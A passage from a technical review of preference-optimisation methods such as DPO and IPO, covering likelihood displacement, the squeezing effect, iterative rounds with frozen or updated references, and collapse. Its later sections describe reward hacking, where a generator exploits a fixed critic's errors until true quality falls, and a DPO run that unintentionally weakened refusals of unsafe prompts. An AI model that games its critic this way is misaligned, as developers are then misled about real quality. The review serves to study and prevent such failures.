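| IPO, higher score always wins | 148 | 148 |

With hard labels, IPO caps the damage but still gives the critic's quirk about D the same weight as the real flaw in A. Training distinguishes the two gaps only in the rows with sampled labels.

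### Outputs that no pair mentions

Both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two outputs in a pair. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner 30%, the loser 30% and all other outputs together 40%. One trained generator gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 5%, 1% and 94%. The winner is five times as likely as the loser in both, so at β = 0.1 both generators have a margin of 0.16 and a loss of 0.62. The KL penalty in the original objective would differ between them. If the other outputs keep their relative proportions, the divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 for the first generator and 0.68 for the second.

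Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues make the argument using linear algebra. They assign every possible output a coordinate and represent each pair as a vector with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. The loss depends on the generator only through the dot products of these vectors with the vector of log-ratios, log π − log π_ref. Because there are far more possible outputs than pairs, infinitely many changes to the log-ratios leave every dot product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. One such change subtracts the same amount from the log-ratios of a winner and its loser, and the freed probability can go to any output outside the data.

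Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking them in reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, but so can probabilities arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1), where the model almost always gives the response that nobody ranked. The contradictory labels give the loss a minimum, but even a single consistent pair leaves the probability of the unranked response undetermined, as in the example above.

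Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a generator minimises the DPO loss, then multiplying the probabilities of all ranked outputs for a prompt by one common factor and distributing the remaining probability over the unranked outputs in any way gives another minimiser.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested what training does with this freedom on a small decision tree with three choices at each step, a stand-in for writing text token by token. They trained a recurrent network first on three example paths and then on one preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to a few paths outside the data, while the ranked paths often lost much of theirs. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results. A single pair is an extreme case, chosen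 to exaggerate the scarcity of data, but the experiment shows that IPO's fixed margin doesn't prevent this shift, because IPO, like DPO, constrains the ratio between the pair's probabilities and not their total.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

The DPO loss does not require the two outputs in a pair to lose probability to other outputs. If every complete output had its own adjustable logit (the number that the softmax function converts into a probability), one DPO step would raise the winner's logit, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so the winner's probability would always rise. But a language model's outputs share parameters, so an update meant for two of them also affects many others, and pushing the loser's probability down can lower the winner's too.

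Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair made the winner more likely and the loser less likely. A response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely, while the probability of unrelated responses barely changed. After one step on a large set of pairs, however, many of the winners had become less likely.

During training, the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses can both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

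The simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a one-token answer. Each model was first trained to imitate the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on one prompt at a time, and the results were averaged over ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was benign because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

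The reversal follows from how a language model computes a token's logit, as the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first coordinate stands for negativity and the second for emphasis, so that "Yes" is (−2, 0), "No" is (2, 0) and "Never" is (3, 1). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). Adding this difference to the context vector changes the logit of "Yes" by +2, of "No" by −2 and of "Never" by −4. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because "No" is less negative than "Never", so a step from "Never" towards "No" is also a step towards "Yes".

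For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal states. With H_w and H_l as the sums of those states over the winner's and the loser's tokens, it is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

The researchers sorted the pairs of a standard dataset by this score and trained a separate model on each of several groups of 512 pairs. The preferred texts became more likely in the low-scoring groups, but lost more probability the higher a group's score was. The number of edits separating the two texts in a pair did not predict this loss, so it depends on how similarly the model represents the texts internally rather than on how similar their wording is.

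In the most worrying result, DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, although the training was meant only to make them refuse. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, ranked refusals above compliance, and used a learned critic to rank the two when both refused or both complied. Both were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Ranking the ties at random instead gave similar results. Hard labels on near-ties can thus do harm when the model represents the two outputs similarly. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that rewards imitation of the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal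 rates less.

A fall in the winners' probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeat an argument that applies when developers have first trained the reference policy to imitate the winners. The winners are then roughly a sample from that policy, so the average of log(π/π_ref) over them approximates −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can only fall as the generator moves away from the reference policy. In their summarisation experiments, quality at first improved while the winners' likelihood fell. The argument does not apply to winners that a critic picked from the top of a large batch, because these are very different from typical samples. Their average probability can rise, and a fall is a reason to check which responses have gained probability instead.

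### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second way that training moves probability out of a pair, which results from the softmax function. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of a token k changes the logit of k by −(1 − p_k) and the logit of every other token i by +p_i. The other tokens that are already most likely therefore get the largest logit increases.

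The table shows one such step for four tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, first against the least likely token and then against the most likely.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% | 2.30 |
| After pushing Z down | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 1.87 |
| After pushing W down | 59.5% | 28.0% | 11.3% | 1.2% | 2.62 |

W gains ten percentage points, although Z had only one to lose. Nearly all of the gain comes from X and Y, which were never labelled as worse. Ren and Sutherland call this effect squeezing, and prove that in such a model the top remaining output always gains. A step against W instead spreads the distribution out. The same loss can therefore narrow or broaden the generator's distribution, depending on whether the rejected output was rare or common.

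The upward push on the winning response offsets some of this. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same distribution, and their effects on other tokens cancel. From the next token on, the contexts differ and the downward push on the losing response acts alone, although shared parameters can carry its effects to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland therefore treat their analysis of a single push as a guide to real training, which is more complicated.

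Their experiments fit the guide well. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from fixed datasets, and tracked winners, losers, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. To see where the probability went, they followed the preferred answer token by token and recorded the probability of the model's top choice at each position. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). Under plain imitation training, the preferred answers had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90. Top choices need not form a good answer, and they suggest that this sharpening explains why some models repeat phrases after preference training. Eight epochs is a long run, however, and the effect should be milder for the many developers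 who make only one pass.

If rare losers cause squeezing, making them more probable beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland trained a model to imitate both the winners and the losers before starting DPO. At first, its answers were slightly worse than those from the usual procedure, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, they won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Other responses also lost probability more slowly, which is directly relevant to breadth, whereas the win rates measure quality.

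Later work largely agrees that the downward push causes squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds very unlikely. The factor σ(−m) should switch off the push on these pairs, but often leaves it too strong. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to downward updates that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimiser that avoids steeply curved regions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that softening the push on the rejected response markedly reduces squeezing.

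Removing the downward push on rejected responses altogether might go too far. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO loss into the half that raises the probability of preferred responses and the half that lowers the probability of rejected ones, and measures what each contributes over time. Early on, the downward half works against the direction the model eventually moves in. Later it helps shape behaviour on data unlike the training set, and the paper suggests that it may be part of why DPO generalises better than imitation.

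### How the choice of pairs changes the update

Because of these mechanisms, the source of the pairs matters even within a single round. Pairs from a fixed dataset, written by people or by another model, often contain losers that the generator would almost never produce, which is the worst case for squeezing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers without access to the model behind a dataset first train their reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between that policy and the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that when the pairs come from the generator itself, the loser is more likely to be a response that already has high probability, and squeezing weakens. The paper offers this as an explanation for why DPO often works better on a model's own samples.

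Sampling from the generator does not prevent likelihood displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models had generated the responses in those pairs themselves. A model's samples tend to resemble one another. On this evidence, the safest pair has a loser that the generator actually produces and a winner that differs from it in the model's internal representation.

The quality of the outputs in the pairs matters as well as their source. Ignoring the influence of one output's update on another's, Kim and colleagues prove that the change in an output's log-probability is proportional both to how often it appears in the pairs and to the gap between its true chance of winning and the chance implied by the generator's scores. That implied chance starts at 50%. With sampled labels, an output that wins 95% of its comparisons starts with a gap of 0.45, while one that wins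 52.5% starts with a gap of 0.025, so the first output's log-probability initially changes 18 times as much for the same number of appearances. With hard labels, two outputs that always beat their opponents get the same update if they appear equally often, however narrowly the critic prefers them. An output that never appears gets no direct update, so the pairs must include good outputs for training to make them common. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to improve the samples over several rounds.

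Wide gaps can reduce breadth. A developer who pairs the highest- and lowest-scored of 16 samples, as in *BEACON*, gets reliable labels and usually dissimilar texts, but leaves the other 14 samples unranked. In the four-candidate example, D makes up only 5% of the reference policy's samples, but 56% of batches of 16 contain at least one D, and D wins in those batches. B and C, which are just as good by the true objective, can win only in the other 44%.

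## What repeated rounds do with a frozen or an updated reference

Developers who train a generator on its own samples usually run several rounds, each with a reference policy. They can keep the original model as a frozen reference throughout, or update the reference after each round to the newly trained generator. This choice determines whether β limits how far the generator moves over the whole run or only within each round.

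### How updated rounds add up

If the critic never changes and the reference is frozen, every round has the same target distribution, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. If the first round reaches this target exactly, later rounds change nothing. Real rounds fall short of the target, so extra rounds can still bring the generator closer to it.

With an updated reference, the second round multiplies the first round's result by exp(r(y)/β) again, and each later round does the same. After t rounds the generator is

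π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t × r(y)/β) / Z_t,

where π₀ is the original model. This is the target of a single round at penalty strength β/t. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove the equivalence for training with automatic checks of correctness, but the proof needs only scores that stay the same from round to round.

In the earlier example with four candidates, A is bad, the others are equally good, and the critic slightly overrates D. With a frozen reference at β = 1, four samples contain 1.70 distinct good candidates, no matter how many rounds are run. With an updated reference, the number depends on when training stops.

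| Updated rounds at β = 1 | Same as one round at β = | A | B | C | D | Distinct good candidates expected in four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34.9% | 39.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 1.70 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.1% | 45.2% | 18.1% | 36.6% | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 34.7% | 13.9% | 51.3% | 2.21 |
| 25 | 0.04 | almost 0 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 95.5% | 1.17 |
| 50 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 99.97% | 1.00 |

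The first seven rounds broaden the generator's output. Later rounds mostly increase D's unwarranted lead, and by round 25, four samples contain fewer distinct good candidates on average than the untrained model's 1.21.

Developers can't detect this from the critic's average score. Shu and colleagues show that the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, so it keeps rising until all the outputs the generator still produces score the same. The KL divergence can also mislead developers if they measure it only from the current reference. In this example, no round moves the generator more than 0.13 from the model the round started with, but fifty rounds move it about 3.0 from the original.

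Limits on how far the model can move in a single round add up in the same way. With hard labels and τ = 0.1, IPO allows a winner's odds against its rival to increase 148-fold in one round. If the same output keeps beating the same rival for ten rounds, with the reference updated each round, the limit becomes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

### What updating the reference is good for

Ten rounds at β = 1, with the reference updated after each round, have the same target as one round at β = 0.1, but actual training may reach that target with only one of the two procedures.

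Part of the reason is sampling. Suppose useful outputs make up 0.1% of the original model's samples, and the critic scores them one point above everything else. A developer who draws 160 samples from that model has a 15% chance of seeing a useful one. If the developer instead draws 16 samples in each of ten rounds, and after each round makes an exact update at β = 1 and resets the reference to the new generator, the chance is practically 100%. Useful outputs then make up 5% of the samples in the fifth round and 89% in the tenth. With a frozen reference, the developer could also sample from the latest generator, but at β = 1 useful outputs would stay at 0.27% of its samples.

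This comparison overstates the benefit of updating, because an exact update makes useful outputs more common even before one has been sampled. In a real run, an update can do this only if the run has sampled similar outputs. Shu and colleagues did find that fresh sampling improved Qwen models where a stored set of samples had stopped helping, but they trained each model only once.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason, based on the path gradient training takes. They assume the scores are the true objective. With a frozen reference, a generator can get close to the best possible score only if the penalty is weak. They construct a case in which the original model produces the best output at least one time in six, and prove that plain gradient ascent drives this output's probability exponentially close to zero while the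 average score rises. Training then stalls, because an output that almost never appears contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

This can happen because gradient ascent changes an output's logit in proportion to its current probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% and scores of 0.9, 1 and 0. The average score is 0.64, so a step of size 1 changes their logits by 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156, 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 and 0.3 × (−0.64) = −0.192. The average score rises to 0.70, but the highest-scoring output's probability falls from 10% to 9.8%. The KL penalty has no effect on this first step because the generator still equals the reference. The exact target would have multiplied the highest-scoring output's probability by the largest factor.

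Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy that combines a strong penalty with an updated reference. Each round then requires only a small change, which gradient training can follow closely, and the changes add up over the rounds. If every round ends close enough to its target, every generator in the sequence produces a top-scoring output at least half as often as the original model did for most prompts. In the case they constructed, the number of gradient steps needed falls from exponential to polynomial.

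The guarantee covers only the outputs with the highest score. In the four-candidate example, that is D alone, so a run that loses B and C entirely still satisfies the guarantee. When the scores come from a learned critic, an updated reference preserves the outputs the critic scores highest, even if those scores are wrong.

### When the generator supplies its own opponents

So far each output's score has stayed fixed. Under IPO, the win rate w(y) replaces the score. If the generator supplies the outputs that y is compared with, those outputs change every round, and so w(y) changes too.

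Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this feedback for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. They assume a known table P, in which P_ij is the chance that people prefer response i to response j, and they assume that every round finds the exact optimum. Their model has two controls:

- α sets how far the reference follows the current generator. At α = 0 the reference is frozen, at α = 1 it is the latest generator, and in between its log-probabilities are a weighted average of the two models'.
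- λ is the share of the compared responses that the current generator supplies. The rest come from a fixed source.

Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength. With β as the penalty strength, one round is

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α × π_ref(i)^(1−α) × exp(w_t(i)/β), with w_t(i) = Σ μ_t(j) P_ij,

where the sum runs over the opponents j, and μ_t(j) = λ π_t(j) + (1 − λ) π_fixed(j) is the chance of drawing opponent j.

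Even within one round, the choice of opponents affects how much training concentrates the generator's output. Suppose two good programs, X and Y, beat faulty programs 99% and 98.5% of the time, and X beats Y 60% of the time. If 90% of the opponents are faulty, the two programs' average win rates differ by only about 0.015, because both beat nearly every opponent. If only 10% are faulty, the difference is about 0.09. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by about 1.2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. So when the opponents come from a generator that already produces mostly good programs, training favors X over Y more strongly.

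Chen and colleagues prove that this happens when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a few good responses score clearly higher than a long tail of bad ones, and the good responses' scores differ enough from one another. With ten good responses out of ten thousand, and a tail at least six points below them, the theorem requires gaps of at least 0.028 between the good ones. DPO avoids the effect if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because its optimal margin then equals the score gap whichever pairs the data contain. For other preferences, Chen and colleagues find that sampling affects DPO in a similar way.

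Skewed sampling can also correct a ranking. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, while Y beats Z 99% of the time. Against evenly mixed opponents, Y has an average win rate of 0.66 and X only 0.51, so IPO favours Y even though most people prefer X to either. If nearly all the opponents are copies of X, X ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats every other, it ranks first under some sampling distribution.

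### Collapse and oscillation over many rounds

For two responses, let ℓ be the logarithm of the odds between them and Δw the difference in their average win rates. Taking logarithms in the update rule gives

ℓ_{t+1} = α ℓ_t + (1 − α) ℓ_ref + Δw_t/β.

If Δw stayed constant and α were below 1, ℓ would approach ℓ_ref + Δw / (β(1 − α)). A partly updated reference therefore behaves in the long run like a frozen one with penalty strength β(1 − α). At α = 0.9 the effective penalty strength is β/10, the same as after ten rounds with a fully updated reference. At α = 1, ℓ does not approach a limit, because every round adds another Δw/β.

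Chen and colleagues prove that the feedback through sampling does not prevent collapse when preferences are consistent. Their condition, strong transitivity, means that responses can be ranked so that the higher of two wins more reliably the further apart they are. Any critic that gives each output a single score satisfies this condition under the Bradley-Terry model. If no two neighbours in the ranking are equivalent, a fully updated reference drives the top response's probability to 1 and the entropy to 0.

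With α below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the top response's share eventually reaches at least

1 − 1 / (exp(λδ / (2β(1 − α))) − 1).

Here δ is the smallest gap in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, counting only the part from the fixed data. With δ = 0.05, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed share is about 60% at α = 0.9 and 99.8% at α = 0.98. The small remaining tie to the original model prevents exact collapse, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

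Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration, because the rounds dilute its influence. When α is below 1, however, the equation for ℓ still includes the original reference's log-odds in full, as ℓ_ref. The other term outweighs them only when β(1 − α) is small compared with the gaps in win rate, so a stronger penalty or a smaller α would restore the influence of a diverse reference.

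Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and the frozen reference and the fixed data source are both uniform. An even split between the three is then a fixed point, but a generator that starts slightly away from it will never settle there if

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

Whichever response becomes common also becomes the usual opponent, so the response that beats it gains next. With a fully updated reference, this happens for any cycle and any positive λ. It can also happen with a frozen reference. If each response wins 70% of the time against the one it beats, and all the data come from the current generator, the left side is 1.33 at α = 0 and β = 0.1. Taking half the data from the fixed source lowers it to 0.33. During an oscillation, the generator may be narrow in every round but produce all three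 responses over the whole run, so which response users mostly get depends on when training stops.

Cycles can arise from a critic that compares two outputs directly or from a group of people who care about different qualities, but not from a critic that gives each output one score.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the generator converges to the same distribution from any starting point:

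α + (λ / 2β) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where ½ is subtracted from every entry of P and the double bars stand for the largest factor by which the resulting table can stretch a vector. The rock-paper-scissors example with half its data from the fixed source satisfies the condition, with a left side of 0.87. For large sets of responses, the condition is very demanding. A simpler version replaces the second term with λd/(4β), where d is the largest number of rivals with which any response is not exactly tied. With a thousand such rivals, a frozen reference and all data from the generator, it would require β above 250. Smaller values may still converge, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

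Convergence doesn't guarantee breadth either. If all the data come from the fixed source, λ is zero and any α below 1 satisfies the condition. The generator then converges to the target for penalty strength β(1 − α), and that target may give one response nearly all the probability.

### Simulations on rated responses

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses to a prompt, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a win probability. Of the resulting tables of win probabilities, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained a cycle. They excluded the remaining third, which were neither. Each simulation began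 with equal probabilities for the four responses and ran for 3,000 rounds, with λ = 0.5 in the main comparison.

On the consistent tables, raising α or λ/β drove the average final entropy close to zero. On the cyclic tables, raising either made the oscillations larger on average, although results varied a great deal between tables. In one cyclic case, the generator oscillated at α = 0.9 with λ/β as low as 0.4, and at α = 0.45 with λ/β at 8. The same patterns appeared when the researchers estimated each win probability from only five simulated comparisons. In a DPO version, β had the largest effect on entropy, and α mattered less than it did under IPO.

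When Chen and colleagues varied λ separately, a larger share of the generator's own data slightly raised the final entropy on the consistent tables under both IPO and DPO, contrary to the general warning against relying on such data. This result is consistent with their bound on the top response's share. Because δ contains a factor of 1 − λ, the bound's exponent is proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is largest at λ = 0.5 and falls to zero at λ = 1. Under the one-round theorem, skewed sampling widens gaps, but many tables of four responses may not meet the theorem's conditions. The evidence that an updated reference narrows the distribution is much stronger than the evidence that sampling from the current generator does.

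The cycles are also partly artificial, since nobody in the dataset preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. They arise because the simulation judges one pair on, say, correctness and another on verbosity. Real groups of labellers may well disagree in this way, but the 118 cases do not show how often.

A model with four responses leaves out most of what makes a language model hard to train. Each response has its own adjustable probability, so training on one pair doesn't carry over to similar responses. Every response starts at 25%, so there are no rare responses for the generator to discover. Entropy therefore starts at its maximum, and the simulations can show collapse but not broadening. They also assume that people's preferences are known and correct, and don't test whether the responses that disappeared were as good as the one that remained. They run for 3,000 exact rounds, far more than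 the handful that developers usually run.

### Iterative DPO on language models

Experiments on real models show that even three rounds can be too many. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO at β = 0.1, using the model from each round as the reference for the next. After every round, the critic UltraRM-13B ranked new samples from the current generator, and the researchers deliberately reversed 10% of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the generator's answers with those of the model before preference training.

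| Labels reversed | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Without reversed labels, quality was still improving in round 3. With 10% of labels reversed, it fell after round 2, and on prompts from a different dataset the win rate dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue call this over-optimisation and attribute it to errors that each new reference passes on to the next round. But the average score from UltraRM-13B, the critic that ranked the training samples, also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. The decline therefore looks more like unstable training under noisy labels.

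As a remedy, Fu and Xue build each new reference by averaging the parameters of all the models so far, with learned weights. With 10% of labels reversed, this raised the round-3 win rate to 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a plain average. Including older models keeps the reference closer to them, much as an α below 1 does, although averaging parameters is not the same as averaging log-probabilities. Fu and Xue did not test a frozen reference or measure diversity, so their experiment does not show whether freezing would have prevented the decline or whether the answers became more alike. Outside language models, *PrefPI* (2026), which applies iterative DPO to a diffusion model that generates trajectories, also reports that training was unstable until the researchers added several stabilising measures.

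In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing the two kinds of reference. They first gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a slight trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. Every later round used DPO, with the latest model's answers as the preferred examples and the initial model's as the rejected ones. When each round continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, the trait usually grew stronger or held steady, and in some runs it became extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model and used that as the reference, the trait mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then growth stopped after the second round.

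The result is consistent with the mathematics of updated references, but the researchers changed the starting point and the reference together, so either change could explain the difference. Their preference labels also rewarded resemblance to the latest model and did not involve a critic's judgement of quality.

Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations that are plausible under the model at each step. It rose at first as the trait grew stronger, and fell only in runs where the text lost coherence. A generator can thus become less predictable word by word while more and more of its answers share the same theme, a change that entropy alone would not show. In one run with the mystical trait, answers remained grammatical, but by the fourth round the sentences were very short and repetitive.

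## How the generator exploits a fixed critic

In the four-candidate example, the critic has so far made only a small mistake, scoring D at 1.2 although D is no better than B and C. Now suppose D is worthless, so the true values of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The critic's scores are still 0, 1, 1 and 1.2, so the target distributions stay the same and only their true value changes.

| β | KL divergence from the reference policy | Probability of D | Average critic score | Average true value |
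|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 5% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 9.7% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.29 | 0.76 | 21.3% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 51.3% | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 2.99 | 99.97% | 1.20 | 0.0003 |

Training helps at first, because A loses probability and B and C gain most of it. The average true value peaks at 0.75, near β = 0.29. Below about β = 0.08, the generator is worse than the untrained model, even though the average critic score keeps rising as β falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

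### Why selection finds the errors

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the change in true value. The change equals the covariance, over the reference policy's outputs, between an output's true value and the factor by which the target multiplies its probability, exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Training therefore helps as long as better outputs tend to get larger factors. In the example, the factor for B and C is 1.58 at β = 1, 2.13 at β = 0.29, 1.39 at β = 0.1 and 0.0009 at β = 0.02. The average true value changes by 0.35 × (factor − 1).

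This formula exponentiates the critic's error, so overrating D by 1.2 multiplies its weight by e^(1.2/β), which is 3.3 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.1.

A test on ordinary samples would give little warning. Consider only pairs in which one output is truly better. When these are drawn from the reference policy, the critic ranks 92% of them correctly, since most compare A with B or C. When they are drawn from the target at β = 0.1, A is almost absent, nearly every pair compares D with B or C, and the critic is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three outputs gets the top score and the original model produces that output only 2% of the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such errors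 "decision-dependent", because optimisation changes which outputs the critic judges.

Even purely random errors attract probability. Suppose the score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An output with a high score is then probably good, but it has probably been lucky as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive that each extra point of score brings on average

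Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

points of true value. With equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average is truly about 2 points above it. The critic's score then exaggerates the progress, but the true value still rises with the score. For the true value to fall, the errors must be worse among the top-scoring outputs than elsewhere.

Such errors can be exploited even when they are rare. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a critic that is perfect except at the top of its range. The experiment uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, rather than training the generator. When the critic errs on only the top 5% of responses, the true value still eventually falls as n grows. That makes sense, since 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one of these responses. From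 roughly n = 50 onwards, choosing among the samples at random, with a preference for higher scores, gave about 10% more true value than always taking the top one.

### Unfamiliar outputs and learned shortcuts

A critic may overrate an output because its training comparisons contained nothing similar. The score is then an extrapolation, and training shifts the generator towards outputs whose extrapolated scores happen to be too high.

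A learned shortcut is an error that the critic learns from its training comparisons. If longer answers usually won because they were more informative, the critic can predict the winners well by rewarding length. The generator then learns to write longer answers without adding information. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would prefer a short one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a critic that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

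Fixing the two causes requires different data. More comparisons of the same kind will not remove a shortcut, because the shortcut predicts those comparisons correctly. The two causes may also overlap, since a shortcut is often most harmful on outputs that are longer or more apologetic than any in the training data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found what seem to be examples of both shortcuts and extrapolation. In their summarisation data, people's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning against critics trained on this data doubled the length of the summaries, which looks like a shortcut. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after training roughly 50% of the model's answers did. The labels showed no overall preference for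 lists, so extrapolation is the more likely cause, although lists may be correlated with some other quality that people did prefer.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a score that consisted almost entirely of shortcuts, rewarding surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, the score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of correctness stayed near zero. Correctness didn't improve even early in training, presumably because citing more cases does not make a conclusion more correct.

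### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Researchers need the true value of many outputs to measure over-optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" critic as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each small critic, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

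The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the critic. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

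Larger critics had a smaller b, so the gold scores of generators trained against them peaked later and higher. Training critics on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter generator started better and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later compared the scores of several methods with the highest possible score at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods fell well below it. The same KL divergence therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

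Surprisingly, runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score whenever they had reached the same KL divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier along the curve, much like early stopping, and did not raise the peak gold score. At a given divergence, it raised the critic score without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other runs. The four-candidate example is partly consistent with their result, since each β only selects a row of the table and none corrects D's score.

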